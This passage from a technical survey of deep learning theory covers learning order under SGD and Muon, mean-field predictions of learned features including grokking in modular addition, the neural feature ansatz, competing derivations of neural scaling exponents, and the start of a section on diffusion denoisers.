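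When the main directions of the inputs don't line up with the modes, the modes no longer grow independently and Saxe's solution fails. Kunin and colleagues conjecture formulas for the order, timing and size of the drops in this case too. The formulas are unproven, but they predicted the growth of the modes well in an experiment with a random target and correlated Gaussian inputs.

#### Components that correlations don't show

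The linear theory can't predict a learning order when the target is uncorrelated with every input. For example, suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 at random and the target is x₁x₂. The target has zero correlation with x₁ and with x₂, so every mode has strength zero. A linear network can't learn this target, but a nonlinear one can, after a plateau whose length depends on higher-order statistics. AGF can in principle handle such tasks because it calculates utility from the neuron's actual nonlinear output, but using it requires working out the highest utility separately for each kind of neuron and data.

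#### A different optimizer or loss

These results all assume some form of gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that Muon, an optimizer that engineers used to train DeepSeek-V4, changes the order in which modes are learned. A simplified version of Muon gives every mode an update of the same size. In the two-mode example, a and b then grow at a constant rate of 1, so u = t² and a mode is complete at t = √s. The weak mode finishes first, at t = 1, and the strong one finishes at t ≈ 1.73.

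Changing the loss can also remove the order. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a simplified language model learned its modes one after another when trained with an ordinary squared loss, but all at the same time with a suitably weighted one.

To see whether this matters in nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the label. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than one trained with Muon. When the pixel and the shape indicated different labels, the final SGD network more often chose the label that matched the shape, while the final Muon network more often chose the one that matched the pixel.

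With a brighter pixel, the advantage reversed, and Muon became better than SGD at recognizing digits without the pixel. This fits the theory if SGD learns the stronger feature first, and if the stronger feature is the digit's shape when the pixel is dim but the pixel itself when it is bright. However, nobody can directly measure the strength of a feature in such a network, so the theory can't predict the brightness at which the advantage reverses.

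Learning one mode at a time can also help a network find structure that different tasks share. In another experiment, a linear network connected seven input sources to seven output sources through a single shared hidden layer. The task was the same for every pair of sources, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD found a hidden layer of rank 4, the smallest that can solve the task, and the network gave correct answers for all 49 pairs. With simplified Muon, the network fitted the 14 training pairs just as well but did poorly on the rest.

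## Predicting which features neurons learn

Alternating gradient flows describe how neurons become active one after another. *Mean-field theory* instead aims to predict the weights, and so the features, that the neurons of a very wide network have after training. The method comes from physics, where theorists replace the forces among a huge number of particles with one average field.

### One neuron and its background

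Take a two-layer network whose output is the average of N neurons,

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x).

Training moves each neuron's weights according to the error that the whole network still makes, y(x) − f(x). The neurons therefore influence one another only through f. In a very wide network, removing one neuron hardly changes f, so one can treat f as a fixed *background* and ask which weights a single neuron ends up with. Randomness in training makes the answer a probability distribution, p(a, w; f). But the background is also the average of all the neurons, so

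f(x) = ∫ aφ(w·x) p(a, w; f) da dw.

This is a fixed-point equation because f appears on both sides. Physicists call its solutions *self-consistent*. Market prices work similarly, since each shopper reacts to the price and the price results from what all the shoppers do.

The distribution p is easiest to write down for *Bayesian* networks. In practice, this means training with weight decay and random noise in every step, for so long that the starting point no longer matters. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, use the form

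p(w) ∝ p₀(w) · exp(C·[Σ e(x)φ(w·x)]²),

where p₀ is the distribution without any data, e(x) is the remaining error on a training example, and C is a constant. Weights become more probable if the neuron's output correlates with the error.

For example, let the target be y = x, let each neuron compute wx, and let c be the fraction of the target that the network has not learned. With convenient constants, p(w) is proportional to e^(−w²/2) · e^(c²w²), a bell curve with variance V = 1/(1 − 2c²). Kernel regression with these neurons gives c = 1/(1 + V). If the weights kept their original variance of 1, c would be 1/2. But c = 1/2 raises V to 2, which lowers c to 1/3, which lowers V to 1.29, and so on until the values settle at V ≈ 1.48 and c ≈ 0.40. The neurons become more sensitive to x, and the network learns 60% of the target instead of half.

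### Training neurons separately

In *Mean field sequence* (April 2026), Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested self-consistency directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a target with two inputs, using a bounded nonlinearity and unlimited data. Each first-layer neuron has two incoming weights, so they could plot it as a point in a plane, and the points formed a cloverleaf.

Vaintrob and Greenspan then trained 2,048 single neurons independently, each from its own random start, on the difference between the target and the trained network's output. Together, these neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When they used a different background from a model closer to the fixed-feature kind, the new neurons did not line up with it.

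The control shows that a neuron's response depends on having the right background. But the experiment covers only one small task, and the shapes were compared by eye. It also needs a trained network to supply the background, so it confirms that the background and the features neurons learn are consistent with each other, but it doesn't predict the cloverleaf in advance.

A commenter on *Mean field sequence* recognized the procedure as the *cavity method* from physics and asked whether it requires a large excess of neurons. The reply was that N neurons sampled from the right distribution give the correct output to within about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs, even if the distribution is complicated. But in narrow networks that pack many features into few neurons, the background needs heavy modification.

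### Modular addition

In addition modulo P, one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by P. With P = 5, for instance, 3 + 4 gives 2. Networks often *grok* this task, which means that they fit the training examples early but start getting new ones right only much later, and quite suddenly. Neel Nanda and colleagues had looked inside a trained network and found signs of a trigonometric method. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel derived the same kind of features from the self-consistency equations, for a Bayesian two-layer network with squared neurons and prime P:

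1. Adding 1 to either number shifts every answer by 1, so the task stays the same apart from the labels. The network's kernel has the same symmetry, which forces its modes to be waves, e^(2πi(kn + k′m)/P), where n and m are the two numbers and k and k′ are frequencies.
2. Multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero q also preserves the task, and turns frequency k into qk. Because P is prime, this connects every nonzero frequency to every other. All the waves in the target therefore have the same eigenvalue, and the remaining error is always the target times a single number a.
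3. In the formula for p(w), the exponent then contains a term proportional to a²rₖsₖ for each frequency, where rₖ and sₖ are the squared strengths of frequency k in the neuron's weights on the first and second number. A neuron gains from this term only if both sets of weights contain the same frequency.

Such a neuron is useful because squaring cos kn + cos km, where k is the frequency in suitable units, produces a term that depends only on the sum of the two numbers. The square contains 2·cos kn·cos km, which equals cos k(n + m) + cos k(n − m), and neurons with different phases can cancel everything except cos k(n + m).

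#### From memorizing to generalizing

When both strengths equal z, the negative logarithm of the probability is, after rescaling, a large number proportional to P times

S(z) = z − gz² + z³.

Here g is proportional to a²/σ⁴, where σ² is the noise level in training. Lowering the noise has much the same effect as adding data.

For small g, the only minimum is at z = 0, where the neuron has not learned the frequency. At g = 1.9 there is a second minimum at z ≈ 0.89, where S is about 0.09. If the large number is 400, a neuron is e³⁶ times less likely to be at this minimum than at z = 0. At g = 2 the second minimum is at z = 1, where S is zero, so both states are about equally likely. The strength therefore jumps from 0 to about 1.

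Physicists call this a *first-order phase transition*, as in the condensation of water vapour. Droplets lower the pressure of the remaining vapour, so the two coexist for a while. Similarly, neurons that have learned a frequency reduce the error a, which brings g back down, so neurons that have and haven't learned it coexist over a range of noise levels. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculated that as the noise falls, this range begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Across the range, the remaining error falls from 100% to about 70% of the target.

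Before the transition, the kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all 160,000 waves in which both frequencies are nonzero. It therefore needs a number of examples comparable to the size of the whole addition table, which amounts to memorizing the table.

#### How well it matched

Vaintrob and Greenspan overstate this result when they describe it as a complete explanation, verified to extremely high precision, that also predicts the fraction of data at which the transition happens. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel solved the equations for modular addition numerically but did not train networks to check the two noise levels. They found only that the predicted weights have the same cosine form as those in earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov. Their calculation uses the full addition table, so it has no held-out examples and does not predict that fraction. The z³ term comes from an extra penalty on large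 weights, which they chose for simplicity, though a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

The quantitative test used another task, in which the inputs were 150 random numbers and the target was the sum of a linear and a cubic function of a single direction. They trained 200 networks for each setting and measured how strongly each neuron's weights pointed along that direction. As they scaled up the networks and the data together, the measured distribution approached the calculated one, and a sharp transition developed near σ² = 0.18. The match was worse close to the transition.

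A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, but these networks began to learn it with 3,000. The linear part is easy to learn and reveals the direction, much as the first term of a staircase target does. In another experiment, with 600 examples, networks of width 700 showed a late, sharp drop in test loss, as in grokking. The equations describe only the final state, so they don't predict when the drop happens.

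### How much data a feature needs

Solving such equations is hard even for two layers. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, December 2025) keeps only how each term scales. It starts from the probability that a network with random weights already computes the target. Each training example can raise the logarithm of this probability by only a limited amount. If the probability is e^(−1000), the network therefore needs at least 1,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

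To estimate the probability, they guess a few patterns that the neurons could form, calculate the negative logarithm of each pattern's probability, and pick the pattern with the lowest value. One example is a two-layer network with d inputs and N neurons. The target is a cubic function of the input along one direction, and the cubic is chosen to be uncorrelated with every linear function. In one possible pattern, M neurons *specialize*, meaning their weights point strongly along that direction.

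- An input weight normally has a variance of 1/d. A weight of size 1 along the direction has a probability of about e^(−d/2), so M such neurons cost about Md.
- The M neurons have to produce the output together, which takes output weights of about 1/M each. Output weights normally have a variance of 1/N, so this costs about M · N · (1/M)² = N/M.

The sum Md + N/M is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is on the order of √(Nd). The table compares this with two other patterns for d = 100, leaving out constants.

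| Pattern | Cost | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy: no neuron changes | d³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All neurons become somewhat more sensitive to the direction | (Nd)^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| √(N/d) neurons specialize | √(Nd) | 100 | 1,000 |

Specialization is the favored pattern here, and the lazy pattern replaces it only if N is greater than about d⁵. If the width grows in proportion to d, the required data should too.

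Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel trained groups of 300 networks to check this. The amount of data needed grew in proportion to d, and the number of specialized neurons grew as √(N/d). However, they counted a target as learned once the output's alignment with it exceeded 0.1, where 1 is full alignment, so the experiment tests the start of learning better than its completion.

They also made predictions for networks that are hard to analyze with exact theories. They correctly predicted that widening the first layer of a three-layer network would move specialization from the first layer to the second. For a simple attention layer with a cubic target, they predicted that the amount of data required would grow as the square root of the context length, so a context four times as long would need twice as many examples. This held in experiments with contexts of up to 720 tokens. On a classification task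 with ReLU neurons, the predictions did not distinguish between two patterns, and only the experiment showed which one the network used.

They list several limits:

- They have not worked out how features pass from layer to layer in transformers and more general convolutional networks.
- The method does not cover features that interact, as in superposition.
- It does not describe the course of training, including features that emerge early.
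- The estimate is a lower bound. When networks overfit, which can happen under mean-field scaling or with very weak regularization, it can become vacuous.

Specialization also makes the mean-field picture less reliable. With N = d, about one neuron specializes, and removing it would change the background a lot. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob identifies this as a case where standard infinite-width methods may fail. Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni exclude this case by assuming bounded nonlinearities. They then prove that a Bayesian network with mean-field scaling can learn a task from a moderate number of examples at infinite width exactly when it can do so at some moderate width, where "moderate" means at most a fixed power of the number of inputs. Their bounds get much worse with depth.

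### Does gradient descent find the same features?

An equilibrium calculation gives the most probable weights, but gradient descent may not reach them in a reasonable time. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel ran their noisy training for 360,000 passes over the data, while large language models train on most of their data only once.

For the cubic target above, the Bayesian estimate is about d examples if the width is proportional to d. The conjecture of Abbe and colleagues implies that SGD needs about d² examples if it uses each one only once, because this target has a leap of 3. For d = 100, that is 10,000 examples instead of 100, ignoring constant factors. Reusing examples can narrow this gap.

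There are also reasons to think that the results carry over to gradient-based training. Vaintrob and Greenspan point out that Bayesian and gradient-based training often produce similar structures, and networks trained by SGD on modular addition do learn Fourier features. Bordelon and Pehlevan's *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* gives a mean-field theory of gradient descent. It applies the same kind of self-consistency condition over the whole course of training, by tracking how similar the network's internal signals are at every pair of times. The theory's solutions predicted training at several widths, depths and strengths of feature learning, but they are much harder to calculate.

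Commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* disagreed about this question. One expected Bayesian probabilities to govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree, but said this still had to be shown. Another called SGD "a meaningfully different thing". So far, the Bayesian calculations predict what kind of feature a network learns more convincingly than how much data or time it needs.

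### The neural feature ansatz

Another approach starts from a regularity that experimenters measured in trained networks. It involves the *average gradient outer product*, G. To compute G, one multiplies every pair of slopes of the network's output with respect to its inputs for each example, then averages the resulting tables over the data. For f = 3x₁ + x₂ with a third input that has no effect, the slopes are 3, 1 and 0, and the diagonal of G contains their squares, 9, 1 and 0. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that G measures how important each input is to the output.

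The *neural feature ansatz* is the empirical rule that the first-layer weights W satisfy

WᵀW ∝ G^s

for some power s. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), the correlation between WᵀW and G was above 0.97 on four tasks of classifying photographs of faces. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses s = 1/2 for networks with one hidden layer and notes that the match is usually high but not perfect, and that it depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

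The two-layer linear network with modes of strength 3 and 1 shows where the power comes from. If both layers share each mode equally, the first layer's weights for the two modes are √3 and 1, so WᵀW contains 3 and 1. The slopes are 3 and 1, so G contains 9 and 1, and its square root matches WᵀW. With L layers, the first layer's weight for the stronger mode is 3^(1/L), so WᵀW contains 9^(1/L) and the power is 1/L. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves this for linear networks of any depth that start with balanced layers. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay makes the rule hold eventually. The paper also constructs nonlinear networks that fit their data arbitrarily well but violate the rule.

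Calculating G requires a trained network, so the ansatz cannot predict the features before training. However, researchers can turn it into a learning method by training a kernel machine, calculating its G, using G to reweight the inputs, and repeating. *Emergence in non-neural models* reports that such machines grok modular arithmetic, so grokking requires neither neurons nor gradient descent.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) replaces the ansatz with a rule derived from first principles, for any weight matrix in a network trained with weight decay. Once training has converged, the pull of the loss on the weights exactly balances the decay. Multiplying this balance by the weights gives

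WᵀW = −(1/λ) · average of (∇ₕℓ)hᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the decay, h is the input to the layer, and ∇ₕℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to that input. For the network abx with x = 1, a desired output of 1, squared-error loss ½(ab − 1)² and λ = 0.1, training ends at a² = b² = 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to x is (0.9 − 1) · 0.9 = −0.09, and dividing by −0.1 gives 0.9, as it should. The formula is exact only at convergence, and many practical runs stop before that.

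## Predicting scaling exponents

The mean-field estimates deal with one feature at a time. A large language model learns an enormous number of features, and yet its test loss falls along a smooth curve as the number of training tokens P grows:

L(P) = L₀ + c/P^α.

L₀ is the *irreducible loss*, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, c/P^α, is the *excess loss*, and α is the *scaling exponent*. Similar formulas describe how loss depends on model size and on compute. Engineers fit such curves to small runs and extrapolate them to large ones. This works without a theory of where α comes from. A simple model should predict α without fitting it to the curve.

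Small differences in α greatly affect how much data a network needs, because halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much. That is 8 times as much for α = 1/3, about 12 times for α = 0.28, and about 1,000 times for α = 0.1.

### Why the irreducible loss matters

Suppose the irreducible loss L₀ is 1.7, the excess loss starts at 1 and α is 1/3. The total loss falls from 2.7 to 2.2 with 8 times the data, and to 1.95 with 64 times the data. Fitting a plain power law to the total loss, without L₀, gives an exponent of 0.10 from the first two values and 0.06 from the last two. The true curve bends on logarithmic axes, where a plain power law would be a straight line.

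Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found published work that left out the irreducible loss. For Pythia, a family of openly available language models, leaving it out changed the fitted model-size exponent by nearly a factor of two, and they warn that the fitted exponent can easily be less than half its true value. The same mistake may explain why Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.095 in 2020, while the 2022 fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which included an irreducible loss, gave 0.28. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, suggest that Kaplan's exponent is low because his formula implicitly set the irreducible loss to zero.

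### Two older explanations

One explanation starts from the dimension of the data. If the inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, so learning is slow when d is large. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives the standard result that the best guaranteed exponent is 2s/(2s + d), where s is the smoothness of the target function (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated). With s = 1, the exponent is 1/3 for d = 4 and 1/9 for d = 16. Applying the formula requires estimating d and guessing s. The formula also suits images better than text, since a sequence of discrete tokens has no obvious geometric surface to measure, as Barkeshli and colleagues point out.

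The other explanation assumes that a language model needs a great many separate skills, and that the k-th most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to k^(−z). After P examples, the model has probably met every skill with a frequency above 1/P, which means roughly the first P^(1/z) skills. The skills it has not met have a total frequency proportional to

P^(−(z − 1)/z),

and the excess loss is proportional to that. For z = 1.5 the exponent is 1/3. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, show that the exponent stays the same if the model has to meet each skill several times before learning it. If all skills are equally common, however, the loss falls exponentially and there is no power law.

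Nobody has a list of a language model's skills, so theorists can't count how often each one comes up and have to choose z to match the curve. An exponent of 0.28 requires z ≈ 1.39. For model size, Zou and colleagues have to assume a second number, for how many skills fit into a given number of parameters. Kernel theory has a similar gap, because it derives the exponent from power laws in the kernel's eigenvalues and the target. It also covers only networks with fixed features.

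Novikov derives the same curve from a third starting point, a mixture of many exponential learning curves with different speeds.

### An exponent from the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replaced the assumed frequencies with two quantities that they could measure. Their idea is that a model with more training data can make use of tokens from further back. The derivation has four steps:

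1. *Correlations fade with distance.* For every pair of tokens, one compares how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. The differences form a large table, and the strength of its strongest pattern (its largest singular value) falls as n^(−β).
2. *Noise hides the weak correlations.* Frequencies estimated from P tokens have errors of about 1/√P. A correlation at distance n therefore becomes visible once n^(−β) is larger than about P^(−1/2). The usable context, meaning the largest such n, grows as P^(1/(2β)).
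3. *Longer contexts make text more predictable.* The *conditional entropy* is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach when it sees only the last n tokens. It falls toward its limit as n^(−γ).
4. *Substitute the usable context for n.* The excess loss then falls as P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

They applied the formula to TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, β is 0.88, so doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data (2^1.76). Since γ is 0.325, doubling the context lowers the excess loss by 20%.

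To test the predictions, they trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on datasets of many sizes. For each size, they retuned the hyperparameters and checked whether a larger network would do better, to make sure that only the amount of data limited the loss.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
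| Measured on the first five points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on all points (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and all of them overlap with the predictions.

A second test used the loss for predicting a token from the n tokens before it, measured separately for each n. According to the theory, the curves for different n should coincide after one multiplies the loss by n^γ and divides P by n^(2β). They did, and the match became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its error range. The LLaMA-style network on TinyStories was an exception, since its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. Those values would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, but the network's overall loss was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues can't yet explain this.

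#### What the formula takes for granted

The formula, which Cagnetta and colleagues describe as free of fitted parameters, was not fitted to the learning curve it predicts, but measuring γ requires a trained network. Long contexts rarely repeat, so counting cannot give the conditional entropy. They instead used the losses of a network trained on the largest training set, at contexts so short that more data had nearly stopped reducing the loss. An engineer using the formula can therefore avoid measuring the whole curve, but still has to train a good network first. Networks of different designs gave similar values of γ, as did a method that only looks up and counts token sequences, so γ seems to be a property of the text. For WikiText, the central estimate comes from only three points.

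The derivation also assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the noise allows. If the loss from using that context badly falls as P^(−δ), with δ smaller than γ/(2β), the exponent is δ instead. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and every estimate was above 0.185. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

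The usable context in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has tested the formula at that scale.

Finally, the fits for both γ and the measured exponents leave out the irreducible loss. If the loss at P tokens equals the conditional entropy at the usable context, then on logarithmic axes the slope of the loss curve is the slope of the entropy curve divided by 2β, with or without an irreducible part. The relation between the exponents can therefore be right even though 0.185 is too low as an exponent for the excess loss. The measured exponent for TinyStories also fell as more points entered the fit, as happens when a curve approaches a floor, but the limited context length of the networks could have the same effect.

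### Exponents that do not depend on the text

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models are the same for all ordinary text. They propose the formula

L = L₀ + a/t^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ,

where m is the width, ℓ the depth and t the training time, counted as the sum of the learning rates of all steps. The text and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients a, b and c. The name *universality* comes from physics, where very different materials can share the same exponents near a phase transition. Each of the three exponents has its own simple model.

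#### Time: one third

A language model gives every possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax*, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the model already ranks them correctly. Let the gap between their scores be sz, where z varies from context to context and s is the overall scale of the output weights. If the right token is practically certain, the loss in one context is ln(1 + e^(−sz)).

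This is close to zero unless sz is around 1 or smaller. The share of contexts with such a small gap is proportional to 1/s, so the average loss is too. The slope of the loss with respect to s is then proportional to −1/s², so gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to 1/s². As a result, s grows as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). Training eight times longer doubles s and halves the excess loss.

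Liu, Liu and colleagues derived the same exponent for any number of tokens. The derivation requires sharply peaked target probabilities and a scale s that is already large but still well below the value that would match the targets. When they made the targets flat in a one-layer network, the loss fell roughly exponentially. They estimate that next-token probabilities in real text are peaked enough.

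In the Pythia models, the loss fell at about the predicted rate. The scale of the scores also grew roughly as t^(1/3), but only at first. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling at the same rate, so growth in scale can't explain the later fall in loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute that later fall to weights changing direction. They saw the same thing in their one-layer network when they added weight decay, but they have no derivation for it.

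#### Width: one

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, start from superposition, in which a layer has more features than neurons, so the features must overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the loss from this interference falls as 1/m. If a network instead stores only the most frequent features and keeps them separate, the exponent depends on how common the features are, as in the skill-frequency explanation. The researchers found strong superposition in the four families of open language models they examined.

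#### Depth: one

If each of ℓ layers contributes an estimate with an independent error, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/ℓ. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for signs of such averaging in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters (*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, 2026). For 99.6% of the tokens, the middle layers all changed the internal representation by similar small amounts. Across Pythia models, the size of these changes was roughly proportional to 1/ℓ.

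Layers that follow a smooth path in ever finer steps would show the same pattern. But in a small artificial network with smooth paths, the loss fell as 1/ℓ³ after enough training. In the real models, neighbouring layers also made only weakly correlated changes, which does not look like a smooth path.

### How well do the fixed exponents fit?

Chinchilla-style runs use each token once, so training time and data grow roughly together, and Liu and Gore replace t by P in the formula. With their coefficients for Chinchilla, a network of width 4,096 and depth 64 trained on a trillion tokens should have a loss of

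1.785 + 1,084/10⁴ + 381/4,096 + 2.98/64 ≈ 2.03.

About 0.11 of this comes from limited data, 0.09 from limited width and 0.05 from limited depth.

The formula also gives the best shape for a network. A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. With these coefficients, the loss for a fixed number of parameters is lowest when the width is about 64 times the depth. If networks keep this shape as they grow, the excess loss due to size falls as the cube root of the number of parameters. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, the total excess loss falls as C^(−1/6), where C is the compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

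Liu and Gore mostly fitted the coefficients with the exponents held fixed. As a check, they also fitted the exponents.

| Models | Runs used | Fitted exponents | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4 of 8 models | time: 0.31 to 0.37 | 1/3 |
| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 | data: 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |
| | | width: 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 |
| | | depth: 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 | data: 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1/3 |
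| | | parameters: 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 |

The agreement is fairly good, but the choice of runs favours the theory. Liu and Gore excluded the runs with the least data (for Chinchilla) or the highest loss (for Farseer), which they considered undertrained. They chose the cutoff that minimised the coefficients' average error in a fit that already assumed the theoretical exponents. They then fitted the exponents freely to the remaining runs.

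The evidence for width and depth is also weaker than for time and data. Width and depth grow in proportion in the Farseer models, which makes their effects impossible to separate. The Pythia coefficients for width and depth come from only six models.

A bigger worry is how much the exponent depends on the method of fitting. Published analyses of the Chinchilla runs have arrived at the following data exponents:

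- 0.28 in the original paper;
- 0.30 ± 0.01 in the paper on depth by Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues;
- 0.34 ± 0.01 in Liu and Gore's fit;
- 0.37 when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted one formula to all model sizes;
- 0.41 on average when they fitted each model size separately, with most values between 0.3 and 0.6.

The stated errors of 0.01 only cover scatter around one chosen formula, and the differences between the fits are many times larger. Halving the excess loss takes 12 times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, and about 5 times as much with 0.41. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that exponents change with the range of runs included in the fit. Their separate fits had a squared error about six times smaller than the single formula. This is partly expected because the separate fits used many more constants, but it may also mean that Liu and Gore are wrong to assume that the effects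 of data and model size simply add up.

### Random walks as a test of both views

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on data with no power laws in it. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each link with equal probability. The transformers had to predict the next point. The researchers then moved toward real language in three stages. They used sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, with the frequencies of English web text, then text generated by small transformers, and finally the web text itself. The table gives average exponents for two-layer networks trained with μP. All the fits include an irreducible loss.

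| Training sequences | Data exponent | Model-size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Token pairs with English frequencies | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| English web text | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Power laws fitted the random-walk losses with a squared error about 24 times smaller than exponential curves did as the amount of data varied, and about 7 times smaller as model size varied. So the loss can follow a power law even when the data contains no power laws, which counts against the skill-frequency explanation as a general account.

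The formula γ/(2β) doesn't apply to the random walk, so the random walk doesn't refute it. The next point depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't help and the conditional entropy stops falling at n = 1. The network only has to learn the table of links, which simple counting would do with an exponent of 1. In Cagnetta and colleagues' notation, the exponent here is δ. The experiment does show that a network can produce a power law without extending its usable context.

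Liu and Gore cite this work in support of universality, but it supports only half of their claim. Power laws appear even when the data has none, as they say, but the exponents are not fixed. The clearest evidence is in the last four rows of the table, where the model-size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.50 while the vocabulary and the type of network stayed the same. The universality formula would not give 1/3 here, because the depth was always two layers, but it would give the same exponent in all four rows.

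Liu and Gore could reply that their exponents hold only for peaked probabilities and large, well-trained networks. The estimated irreducible loss was 5.40 for the token pairs and 3.18 for the web text, so the token pairs had much flatter probabilities. The data exponent also moves toward 1/3 as the sequences become more predictable. The value for web text varied by about 0.09 between model sizes, so it is compatible with 1/3.

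### An experiment that would separate them

According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the exponent depends on the text's γ and β, whereas according to Liu and Gore, changing the text changes only the coefficient. Liu and Gore suggest that both views may be right at different stages of training, with exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 early on, when the network's probabilities are still flat, and 1/3 later. Part of the difference between the exponents could also arise because Liu and Gore subtract the irreducible loss and Cagnetta and colleagues do not.

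TinyStories and WikiText are too similar to show whether the exponents follow γ/(2β) or stay near 1/3. Their predicted exponents differ by 0.044, with a combined uncertainty of 0.028. A better test would use artificial languages, since theorists already have some in which they can set γ and β independently. It would train the same transformer on several of these languages until its probabilities are sharply peaked, and include an irreducible loss in the fit to every curve.

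Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind for depth in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*. Their networks predicted the label of a new input from a list of labelled inputs, and they varied how quickly the variance of the data fell from one direction to the next. Without softmax in the attention, the depth exponent changed with the data, consistent with the older theories. With softmax attention and the harder task of averaging the labels of the two most similar inputs, the exponent was close to 1 for all the data they tried.

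No single task showed both behaviours, which weakens the comparison. Softmax attention solved the easy task with one layer, and attention without softmax stopped improving on the hard task after one or two layers. The softmax network also, by design, averages its layers' separate predictions to produce its output, which makes a 1/ℓ law much more likely. Peng and colleagues saw signs of the same law after relaxing some of these simplifications.

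For the data exponent, one would also have to separate the number of training steps from the number of distinct tokens, which grow together when a network sees each token only once. Liu and Gore believe that the number of steps limits current language models, and that further steps on reused text could keep lowering the loss. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, repeating the same text can't reveal correlations hidden in its sampling noise, so the loss should level off once the network has learned to use as much context as the text allows.

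## Predicting the images a diffusion model generates

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Theorists have tried to predict every pixel of these images, a much more detailed prediction than a scaling exponent, which sums up a whole learning curve in one number.

Many diffusion models add no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the network determine the image. The choice of network often matters little. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found that different architectures turn the same noise into nearly the same image. In *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), images from many independently trained CIFAR-10 models were nearly indistinguishable. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) found this agreement even between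 networks whose training sets shared no images, provided the sets were large enough. The image must therefore depend mostly on something these networks share, so it might be possible to calculate the image without knowing their weights.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

During training, one adds noise of standard deviation σ to a training image, and the network has to estimate the original from the noisy version z. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is an average of all the training images xᵢ, each weighted by the probability that it was the original:

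estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−|z − xᵢ|²/(2σ²)).

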